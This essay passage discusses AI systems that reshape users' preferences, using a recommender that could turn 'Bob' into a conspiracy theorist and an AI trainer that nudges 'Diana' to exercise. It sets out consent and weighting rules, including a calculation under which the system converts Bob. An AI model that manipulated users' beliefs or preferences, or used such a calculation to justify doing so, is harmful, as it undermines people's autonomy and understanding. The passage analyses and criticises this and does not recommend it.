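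A system could also change the preferences that consent relies on. If it persuades Bob that open-minded people welcome conspiracy theories, he may sign the consent form sincerely. The economist David George, whose work Carroll and colleagues discuss, argues that people's preferences about their preferences can still serve as a standard as long as the two don't change together. But a persuasive system might well change both.

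Parfit explored a still more basic problem, which is that people can only evaluate their lives from their point of view at a particular time, even when they try to consider the whole life without favouring any part of it. His *present-aim theory* says that it is rational to act on one's present aims without giving extra weight to future ones. This is close to the initial-reward objective, which leads Derek to poetry.

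Pettigrew thinks people can choose rationally for their changing selves by taking a weighted average of what the different selves want. Applied to Bob, with weight w on his natural self and 1 − w on the conspiracy theorist, one step of showing him conspiracy theories is worth

−100w + 100(1 − w),

and one step of inaction is worth

10w − 100(1 − w).

The two are equal when w, the weight on natural Bob, is about 0.65. Above that, the system should leave him alone. Below it, the system should show him conspiracy theories, so with equal weights it converts him. The calculation shows what follows from the weights, but a developer still has to choose them. Carroll and colleagues add that someone who reassesses the weights at every step may start plans and then abandon them, and that each Bob's rewards may already include how much he cares about his other self.

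### The same numbers in a kinder story

Diana is lying on the couch, tired, scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she rates being nudged −100 and being left in peace 10. A nudge makes her energetic, and she then rates nudges 100 and their absence −100, even when she imagines being tired again. Her ratings and the way the actions change her are the same as in Bob's case.

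Carroll and colleagues constructed the example to show that no rule based only on actions, rewards and probabilities can treat the two cases differently. The system pushes both people if it adds up real-time rewards, and leaves both alone if every possible self gets a veto. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and would be appalled at what happens to Bob.

A critic could say that the description is just incomplete. Kanwal and Tran's rule against making factual errors worse would distinguish Bob's story from Diana's, since conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs and exercise gives Diana none. But the rule doesn't help us choose between two questions about a holiday when both are accurate and one makes people love the coast. Carroll and colleagues accept that a complete description might contain whatever distinguishes such cases, but they doubt that anyone could write one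 for a system that talks to people about everything from hobbies to politics.

They are still cautiously optimistic. People have no agreed theory of how to help someone whose preferences are changing, yet they generally help one another in ways that most of us find acceptable. An AI assistant might learn to do the same without a formula for the best possible influence. This hope is reasonable, but friends have some advantages. A friend who drags Diana out for a run usually knows whether she has asked for this before, and can see whether she is lazy tonight or ill. A friend's mistake also affects only one person, while a popular AI fitness trainer that followed the same mistaken rule would affect millions.
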